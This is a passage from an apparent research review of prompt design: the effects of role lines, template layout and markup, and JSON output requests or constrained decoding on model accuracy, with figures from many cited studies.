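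Hu and colleagues had no social science persona, so they used a "helpful assistant" instead of an expert for those questions. In the Qwen results, all of the loss in accuracy came from the two groups of subjects with this substitute, while the science and humanities experts left accuracy unchanged. In the *ReasonLab* experiment, a clause of role framing seems to have raised scores by prompting the model to reason before answering, but this test gave roles no chance to help in that way.

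The MT-Bench gains are uncertain because each category has only ten questions. With a role, Llama's extraction score rose by 1.65 points, but Mistral's fell by 2.73, and Mistral did worse in all eight categories.

### Stored knowledge and trained behaviour

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stage of training at which a model learns each ability. The model learns facts in pretraining, and it learns tone, layout, refusal and how to follow a role in instruction tuning. A role can therefore strengthen the other behaviours learned in instruction tuning, but it can't add facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role also interferes with recall by putting the model into an instruction-following mode.

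Some of their results fit this account. Mistral-7B, which has no default system prompt, had the smallest changes in MMLU accuracy and refusals among the three ordinary chat models. Llama, which they consider the most optimised for system prompts, had the largest changes in both. The two R1 models refused almost nothing with or without a role, as would be expected if their later training had removed their tendency to refuse. However, the researchers cut off every response to a harmful request after 256 tokens. The R1 models reason at length before they answer, so some responses may have ended before reaching a refusal.

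Other results fit Hu and colleagues' explanation only because of how they sorted the tasks. They attribute the improvement in MT-Bench's reasoning scores to formatting learned in instruction tuning, and the drop in its maths scores to logic learned in pretraining. Both categories need logical steps, so it would have been hard to predict that their scores would move in opposite directions. For the R1 models, matching the role's expertise to the task hardly mattered. R1-Llama-8B scored 5.35 on reasoning with no role, 6.35 with the matching expert and 6.24 on average across all the roles, so the extra text alone may have been enough to raise the score.

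They also tried to keep the benefits of role prompts without the losses. They used context distillation to train an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, on answers that a role had improved, and added a gate that switches the adapter on only for questions likely to benefit. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the combined score on all the tests from 71.8 to 73.5 out of 100 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. Role prompts scored 72.2 on the same combined measure.

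Work on activations supports the idea that a role keeps influencing the answer. *As X, Do Y* (2026) found that just before a model begins to answer, the effects of the role and the task on its activations roughly add. Substituting activations at that one point did not displace the role's effect, because the model keeps attending to the role text as it writes. These results don't show that the role blocks recall of facts.

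A role can also change accuracy by making a model favour one answer regardless of the case. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor or seek emergency care. The prompts differed only in a line such as "You are an emergency department physician." Emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary care cases. A general tendency to send people to hospital would produce this pattern without any improvement in medical judgement. Adding a temperament to the role had unpredictable effects. The "cautious" physician declared more emergencies than the "bold" one in some models and fewer in others.

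### Advice, explanations and explicit rules

A role has more room to help with open-ended questions, because an answer can be deeper or better suited to the reader without being more correct. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 such questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. In the most elaborate condition, software searched a library of 38 expert roles and another model picked the best match.

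| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Safety | Clarity | Average of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.693 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.626 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Matched expert | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.809 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The averages are almost the same because the expert roles made answers deeper but less clear. Answers with a matched role were longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. On requests for advice, such as from someone who has had chest pain for three days, the matched role scored slightly higher on average than no role (4.403 to 4.376). On requests for explanations, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, no role scored higher (4.435 to 4.319). The gain on advice is tiny, and Xiao and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, so it is weak evidence for adding a role to every advice prompt.

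Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on real requests. They collected conversations where users had given a chatbot a role, then made a second version of each request without the role. They added the same one to three rules to both versions, choosing rules that software could check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences.

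All eight models broke the rules more often when given a role. The share of answers that followed every rule fell from 78.4% to 58.3% for GPT-5.4, from 74.9% to 58.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 89.4% to 60.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Compliance fell most for rules about what went into the text, such as required words, length or a fixed closing phrase, and less for rules about titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues suggest that the detail and explanation a role encourages compete with the rules. Answer length alone doesn't explain the failures, since adjusting for it made almost no difference.

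Depth scores rose for most of the models. Adding the words "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries changed the response from a generic prediction method to an answer that dealt with the rarity of septic patients in the data and warned about giving fluids to people with brain injuries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's depth score did not change, and its answers became slightly less complete.

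Longer answers accounted for much of the gain in depth. Among the Qwen models, whose answers lengthened most, the gain shrank from 0.965 points on a five-point scale to 0.357 after adjusting for length. The gain also varied by judge. On a sample of 200 pairs, it was between 0.28 and 0.37 with three judges, but 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Three people who marked a sample without knowing which answers came from prompts with a role largely agreed with the main judge about depth. Experts may find some other qualities harder to assess. When Abdullahi and colleagues had three clinicians compare answers from medical and non-medical roles, the clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about reasoning.

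Ji and colleagues' results seem to contradict Hu and colleagues' claim that roles improve format, but the two experiments measured different things. In Hu's experiment, a model judge gave higher scores to answers whose layout suited the task, such as a professional email with a subject line. Ji's software checked whether answers followed rules that the user had spelled out. A role can make an answer look more like an expert's work and still lead the model to ignore a word limit.

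### When to include a role

Leaving out the role line is the sensible default when the goal is factual accuracy. A specific role sometimes helps a large model, but no one has found a reliable way to choose one in advance. A developer who chooses a role by testing should confirm the gain on new questions. If the role helps because it describes the task, a direct instruction is easier to check and less likely to bring in irrelevant details.

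For tone and format, an expert role is useful when the reader wants a specialist's depth and vocabulary. It is a poor choice when the reader needs a plain explanation or when a program needs the output to follow exact rules. If a template needs both an expert tone and a strict format, the developer should measure how closely the output follows the format with and without the role.

A safety role can help a model refuse harmful requests if the model has already learned to refuse. Hu and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, and it is unknown whether the role also makes models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. Their test also stopped after one reply, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts through a long conversation.

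## The same prompt in different layouts

In 2023, models often gave different answers to prompts that differed only in details such as the colon after a heading. Unlike a role line, these details give the model no information about the task, so they should not affect the answers. The strongest models have since become less sensitive to them, and some of the early evidence depends on how researchers graded the answers.

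### Separators, spacing and capitals

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates many layouts of one prompt. Its basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separator, the descriptor's capitalization, the spacing between fields and the style of list labels. It never changes the descriptor's wording or the order of the fields. If the labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

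Here is one question in two of these layouts, with an invented passage. The model has to classify the stereotype as being about gender, profession, race or religion.

```
passage:The accountant spends every weekend racing motorbikes.
 answer:
```

```
passage The accountant spends every weekend racing motorbikes.
 answer
```

On this task, accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Guessing among four labels would score 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model towards a wrong label.

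Sclar and colleagues define a model's spread on a task as its accuracy with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst:

spread = maxᵢ accuracy(layout i) − minᵢ accuracy(layout i)

Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. Their search program, FormatSpread, needs far fewer because it spends most of its budget on promising layouts:

1. Give each layout a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, based on the accuracy of the original layout.
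2. Draw one number from each distribution and pick the layout with the highest draw.
3. Test that layout on a small batch of new questions and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then use the other half to look for the worst layout in the same way.

This method is Thompson sampling with Beta distributions. If the original layout scored 50%, every layout starts at Beta(5, 5), which has a mean of 0.5. A layout that then gets 16 of 20 questions right moves to Beta(21, 9), with a mean of 0.7, and becomes more likely to be picked again. With 51,200 answers, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of answers equally among the layouts came within 4 points.

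Improving a layout one small change at a time would not work, because accuracy moved in the same direction over two successive changes only about a third of the time, as expected by chance.

The researchers tested 53 tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. With only ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for the mid-sized LLaMA-2-13B was 76. The spread persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. With 320 layouts, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.

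Spread is the gap between the best and worst layouts, so it cannot shrink as researchers try more of them. Across 500 layouts of each task, the median standard deviation was about 4 points, so an ordinary choice of layout usually lowered performance much less than the worst one did.

Knowing which of two layouts worked better on one model barely helped predict which would work better on another. The better of two layouts on LLaMA-2-7B was also better on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was only 61%. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who compare models report results over a range of layouts. They consider a single layout that works well enough a valid choice for someone building a product.

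### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares whole templates with the same content written as plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), JSON and YAML (a data format based on indentation). Each template has a persona, instructions, examples, a description of the output and the user's request. The table gives the best and worst results on MMLU and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

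| Model | MMLU: best | MMLU: worst | HumanEval: best | HumanEval: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | JSON, 59.7% | Markdown, 50.0% | JSON, 59.8% | Plain text, 40.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Markdown, 81.3% | JSON, 77.8% | Plain text, 76.2% | JSON, 22.0% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Markdown, 81.2% | JSON, 73.9% | Markdown, 86.6% | Plain text, 82.9% |

On MMLU, the best markup for GPT-3.5 was the worst for both versions of GPT-4, and vice versa. A developer who chose JSON after testing templates on GPT-3.5 would have had to repeat the tests for GPT-4 a few months later.

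The 22% is harder to interpret. The June version of GPT-4 solved most of the problems in plain text, and the November version scored at least 82.9% in every format. JSON may have led the June version to write its replies in a form that didn't run as a program.

He and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to the Markdown and JSON versions of only 16% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was about 50% in one format and 60% in the other, so even two unrelated sets of answers would both be right on about 30% of questions. The comparison therefore probably counted some answers as different that differed only in form.

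### Newer models

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 newer models as agents that write database queries. The agents looked up the structure of the database in files written in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact format designed for language models. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON. The overall differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.484).

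Individual models varied more:

| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Spread in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 78% | 76% | 76% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% | 20.1 |

McMillan gives a range of 1.6 to 5.4 points for frontier models and 9.8 to 20.1 for open ones. The frontier range includes GPT-5 mini but not Claude Haiku 4.5, though both are cheaper models from leading laboratories.

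Chance could account for much of this. The main experiment had 8,401 runs, or about 100 for each combination of model, format and way of supplying the files if evenly divided. An accuracy of 75% on 100 runs has a standard error of 4.3 points. The frontier models' spreads are within the range that chance alone would produce, and even Haiku's 12.2-point spread may be partly noise. Llama 4 Maverick's 20-point spread is harder to explain by chance. The experiment also varied only the files the agents read, so it is weaker evidence about the layout of a whole prompt.

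*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models using templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. Almost all the chat models were less sensitive to these differences than their base models, and sensitivity fell as size increased within a model family. Adding one worked example also reduced sensitivity sharply. These findings are compatible with the 2023 results, which showed only that size, tuning and examples do not eliminate sensitivity.

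Frontier models also appear to remain sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions in several ways and measured the drop in accuracy from the original to the worst variant of each kind. Typos, split words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, which is closer to a change of layout, lowered it by only 1.9 and 0.8 points, compared with 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures probably overstate the effects, because they use the worst variant and a single run of each test. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning.

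### How marking affects the result

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from marking software that misses correct answers in an unexpected form. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six sets of questions. For multiple choice, they compared the probabilities of the options and ignored written answers, the kind of scoring behind Hu and colleagues' MMLU results. If a template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", those probabilities may poorly predict the answer it would have written.

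With this scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. For mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a model judge isn't always necessary.

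Sclar and colleagues' results on the stereotype task above support this argument. The layout without colons did better when software ranked the options by probability. When software instead checked the start of the model's written reply, the layout with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%. Since the result depends on the scoring method, it can't simply show which layout the model understands.

But average scores can stay stable even when individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the answers, and on 73% of questions the verdict was the same for all 12 templates. On the other 27%, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Those changes largely cancelled out in the average, but a user who asks a question only once can still get a wrong answer because of the template.

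A model judge's verdicts may also depend on the wording of its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this sensitivity before they treat a judge as a neutral replacement.

### Proposed causes

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause in the model's activations. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δh be the difference between them. If the difference is small, the change in the log probability of the correct next token has an approximate upper limit:

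|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first factor is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the activations. The second is the distance between the two prompts' activations. An image classifier brings pictures of the same kind closer together over most of its layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70. Typos moved the activations further than changes in spacing and capitals did, and paraphrases moved them least.

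A high upper limit on the change in output doesn't mean that the change will be large. Liu and Chu also forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer and found that sensitivity fell. This confirms that the difference passes through the activations, but making two internal states identical would be expected to make the outputs more alike. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because they scaled its activations to equal length before measuring distances but defined Δh as a plain difference. Activations often grow in later layers, which alone would increase the distance. None of the language models had more than 4 billion parameters.

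Qin and colleagues instead split the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words, which they call interactions. For two words, the interaction is the part of the score that appears only when both are present:

I(lay, eggs) = v(lay, eggs) − v(lay) − v(eggs) + v(neither)

Here v is the log odds of the correct answer with the other words in the question and its options masked. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, a small change to the template barely changed the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", from 0.62 to 0.61, but reduced the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. In general, interactions among many words were the least stable, and larger models and chat training mainly made interactions among fewer words more stable. Most of the important interactions changed even when the answer stayed the same.

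These sums match the output of any network by construction. They therefore show where the instability lies, but not why training left it there.

Some of the instability may come from near ties between answers. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, altered the questions themselves and found that prompts with less stable answers also had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.88. Answers were less stable when the software sampled tokens than when it always took the most probable one, which suggests that the leading answers had similar probabilities. If two answers are almost tied, a change as small as a colon might switch which one the model gives. This would also help explain why stronger models, which have fewer near ties, tend to give more stable answers.

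### Training against sensitivity

Developers can train a model on many versions of each prompt. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes training on nine combinations of formats for presenting and calling software tools. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports tests of several training methods on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, using templates that differed in wording as well as layout.

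Training on different versions of a prompt can push a model's weights in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, 57% of the weights were pushed up by at least one template and down by another. Ordinary training averages these changes, and this averaging cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh developed Prompt-TIES to reduce the cancellation. It discards the smallest 20% of the changes from each template, finds the direction with the greater total for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If the changes from three templates are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, ordinary training uses their mean, +0.2, while Prompt-TIES uses +0.4.

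On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a variant that discards changes at random roughly halved the variation in each question's score across templates. This advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained only small adapters on those models, using them in place of changes to the full weights, and suggests that this was the reason. The methods also did little to improve the average score on the worst template, and the models were sometimes consistent only in giving the same wrong answer every time. Ordinary training on a shuffled mix of all the templates gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but did not reliably make individual answers more stable.

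The thesis also helps explain why choosing a better template does not solve the problem. Suppose two templates each get one of two questions right, but not the same one. Both score 50%, so neither looks better, yet changing the template changes both answers. When Sadrieh compared the templates' overall scores, differences like these cancelled out, which hid an average of 54% of the gap between the best and worst template on individual questions.

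### Choosing a markup

These results don't support advice to use one markup, such as XML or Markdown, for every prompt. For a current frontier model, a developer can reasonably choose whichever layout is easiest to read and maintain. For a small or open model, it is worth testing a few layouts on the actual task, with enough questions to tell a real difference from chance, and testing again after changing models. Markup can still help separate rules from long background, and the format of the answer is a separate decision.

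Token use may be a better reason to prefer one format, but it also depends on how the format is used. *K2-Horizon* reports that Markdown took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON for tool definitions. McMillan's agents used 60% more tokens with Markdown than with YAML, because each search of a file returned more text. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML ones, yet the agents used 38% more tokens with them, partly because some models chose unsuitable search terms. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches in TOON to find what it found in three in YAML.

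Rewriting a prompt in a new format can also change its content. Early versions of the *K2-Horizon* conversion software left out or distorted parts of the tool definitions. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) gave GPT-4o the HumanEval problems in their original form, in three consistent formats, and in a version that another model had reworded. GPT-4o solved slightly more problems with consistent formatting and significantly fewer with the reworded prompts.

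## Asking for the answer in JSON

If the dinner template described earlier supplied a shopping app, the app might need each dinner in this form:

```
{"day": "Monday", "dish": "Beef and cabbage stir-fry", "minutes": 25}
```

A schema lists the keys an answer must have, such as "day", "dish" and "minutes", and the kind of value that goes with each, such as a number for "minutes". Developers either ask the model for JSON or force it to produce JSON. Researchers disagree about how much this lowers accuracy, and about whether the asking or the forcing causes the drop.

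### Four ways to get JSON

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the output format section of the template, but the model may not comply. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models for JSON and three other formats, and only 55.7% of the replies were valid.

In 2023, OpenAI introduced a setting called JSON mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), it makes the model more likely to produce valid JSON but doesn't guarantee a particular schema, so the shopping app might receive "meal" where it expects "dish". The prompt still has to ask for JSON, or the model may produce blank space until it reaches the token limit.

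A developer can also supply a schema that software enforces through constrained decoding, which lets the model emit only tokens that fit the required format. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer this. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's software also adds a system prompt that explains the format, so a developer who uses the enforcement is also prompting the model for that format.

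The fourth way is a tool call. The developer describes a function, such as one that saves a dinner to a calendar, and the model fills in the arguments as JSON. The model can write some text first or skip the call, unless the developer forces the call.

### How constrained decoding works

Suppose the model has written everything up to the value of "minutes", and only three tokens are possible next. The schema requires a number, so the software sets the probability of "about" to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.5, so they add up to 1 again.

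| Next token | Model's probability | Fits the schema | Probability after masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 25 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 |

In general, with m(w) equal to 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability of a token w is

p′(w) = p(w) m(w) / Σ p(v) m(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. "25" is still one and a half times as likely as "40". The mask adds no information about how long the dish takes to cook.

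Masking can still change which answer the model gives, because it checks only one token at a time. Suppose the schema permits just two dishes, "beef stew" and "omelette". The model gives "beef" a probability of 0.6 and "omelette" 0.4, but after "beef" it would write "tacos" 90% of the time and "stew" 10%. The probability of "beef stew" is therefore 0.06, and sampling the two permitted answers in proportion to their probabilities would give "omelette" 87% of the time. Masking instead gives "beef stew" 60% of the time, because "stew" is the only word it allows after "beef". Researchers have developed sampling methods that reduce this bias, but computing the correct probabilities exactly is impractical.

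### Valid syntax and correct answers

An enforced schema guarantees the form of the answer but not its content. A plan that served satay to the child with the peanut allergy would still fit the dinner schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide tells developers to expect mistakes in the values. It also warns that a model may invent values to fill the keys when the user's input has nothing to do with the schema.

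The format guarantee has exceptions too. A model may refuse a request in ordinary prose or reach its token limit before the closing brace. Anthropic's version can also change the capitalization of a value chosen from a fixed list, which breaks a program that requires an exact match.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the form and content of tool calls separately. Enforcing the schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that a program could read from 84.5% to 100%, but it raised the share with the right function and arguments only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B already produced readable calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. When no function suited the request, Mistral refrained from calling one only 46% of the time.

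### The first study and the reply

The dispute over accuracy began with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, who tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks. They averaged each score over nine versions of the prompt. These are some of their results on GSM8K, the school maths problems, when they asked for JSON without enforcing it:

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema given | JSON, schema in the prompt |
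| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON made a clear difference only to Llama's score, but specifying the keys sharply lowered three of the four scores. Some of the drop came from broken JSON rather than bad arithmetic. Tam and colleagues report that software could not read about 60% of Haiku's JSON replies on this test and 23% of Llama's. Scores rose when they had a model repair those replies.

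On another task, which was to join the last letters of several names, JSON mode did much worse than a plain request for JSON. This was because every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 put the "answer" key before the "reason" key, so the reasoning came too late to improve the answer. On classification tasks, which needed less reasoning, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software. He found that one of the JSON-mode prompts for the letters task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give the schema. The free-text prompt had specified the answer's format. When Kurt wrote a prompt with the schema and a worked example, Llama 3 8B scored 77% with enforced JSON, compared with less than 10% in the original chart.

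This is good evidence that a poor prompt caused the collapse. Kurt's further claim, that enforcement improves accuracy, has less support. His scores with and without enforcement were 78% and 77% on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on the letters task, and 44% and 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The letters task had only 150 questions, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. Both of its scores also came from a prompt that asked for JSON, so comparing them doesn't test JSON against free text. Kurt also ran a free-text prompt, which scored 66%, but it lacked the JSON prompt's expert role, so that comparison has the same flaw he found in the original study.

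His objection also doesn't cover all the evidence. The last column of the GSM8K table above comes from prompts that included the schema. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement, and it scored 91.7% on GSM8K against 94.6% in free text, though it did slightly better with the schema on the letters task. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, reports a larger drop for Google's Gemini on shuffled objects, from 97.15% in free text to 86.18% with a JSON schema.

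### The request or the decoder

Many later researchers assumed that masking caused the losses and tried to improve the decoder. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption by running the same prompts with constrained decoding on and off. They used ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), and questions in competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Their small schemas had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The table gives free-text accuracy and the percentage-point change from it, with separate reasoning turned off.

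| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format also enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (enforced for JSON only) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
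| Grok 4.1 Fast (enforced for JSON only) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy mainly to asking for a format, rather than enforcing it. With the fullest prompt, which included both the schema and examples, asking for a format lowered the six open models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

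Asking for a format may make a model write out less of its reasoning. Seventy-one percent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because the models ran at temperature 1 and answered each question only once per prompt. Running the free-text prompt a second time would have shown how many.

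The marking method also affected the results here. Lee and colleagues first marked the maths answers with software, which missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. When they switched to a model judge, the average measured loss on maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

GPT-5.4 nano is an exception to their conclusion. It did slightly better when asked for a format, but enforcing XML lowered its maths score by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, so OpenAI may have trained the model to work under a JSON grammar but not under others.

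The losses extended to prose. Asking Qwen3 32B to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered a judge's score for its writing from 56.7% to 49.9%. The score stayed low when the researchers removed the markup before judging, so the judge was not just marking down the LaTeX.

The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost on reasoning questions when it answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Letting the model think before it replied improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

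### Large schemas and hard problems

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much JSON hurts performance depends on how much capacity the model has left after working on the problem. The main test used 100 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH set and a 1,774-character instruction asking for JSON with the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Another prompt asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose.

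| Model | Step by step, free text | Same analysis in prose | Same analysis in JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose prompt serves as a control, showing how much of the loss comes from the extra demands. For GPT-4o mini, they lowered the score by about 9 points, and JSON lowered it by another 19. Most of Haiku's loss came from the length limit. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit that limit. Raising it to 8,192 brought Haiku's score to 84.0% and recovered most of the loss. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing when it was raised.

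Fan also compared several ways of getting JSON from GPT-4o mini on the same problems:

| Method | Correct | Typical length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long written instructions for JSON | 34% | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10% | 328 |

The gap between free text and JSON mode could be due to chance. The model did significantly worse with the long instructions than in JSON mode, so JSON syntax can't explain all of the harm. Under the forced tool call, the model wrote the arguments without working through the problem first. When Fan made the tool optional, the model used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

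Shortening the schema removed most of the loss. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, GPT-4o mini scored 58.3%, about the same as in free text. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%.

These results fit the idea of limited capacity, but Fan has no independent measure of a model's spare capacity. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate in free text, so accuracy alone would not have predicted which of them the large schema would hurt. Fan points out that Sonnet needed far fewer tokens to solve the same problems, which suggests it had more capacity to spare. But in a later rerun with the large schema, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its scores with other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the earlier figures, but the rerun weakens the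 claim that strong models can handle a large schema without losing accuracy.

### Why the results differ

Verma reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues, from five runs on 200 GSM8K problems with the models' thinking turned off:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 |
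| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 |

Here, asking for JSON helped two of the models and lowered the third's score by 3.4 points. Most of the harm came from the decoder. Verma considers the gpt-oss-20b result with the format enforced to be noisy, but Llama's loss is far too large to dismiss as noise.

Problem difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement about how asking for JSON affects scores. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, and asking for JSON lowered its score on their competition problems by 9.1 points, from 84.0%. On Verma's school problems, it raised the score by 4.2 points. Fan found the same contrast within a single experiment, where even the long JSON instructions changed GSM8K scores by no more than 4 points. The two Qwen tests also used different prompts, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

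Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no points in Lee's tests but 36 in Fan's, and schema size may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used a two-field schema and allowed 8,192 tokens. When Fan used a similarly small schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score in the same batch.

Lee's and Verma's results on the decoder are closer than their conclusions suggest. Lee's average of 1.6 points covers four formats and three subjects, while Verma tested only JSON and only maths. When Lee tested JSON on maths, asking for the format lowered the six open models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing it in the decoder lowered them by a further 4.3. The drop from enforcement ranged from zero for two of the models to 10.9 points for SmolLM3. Fan did not test this kind of constrained decoding, so Fan's results can't show whether the decoder lowers scores.

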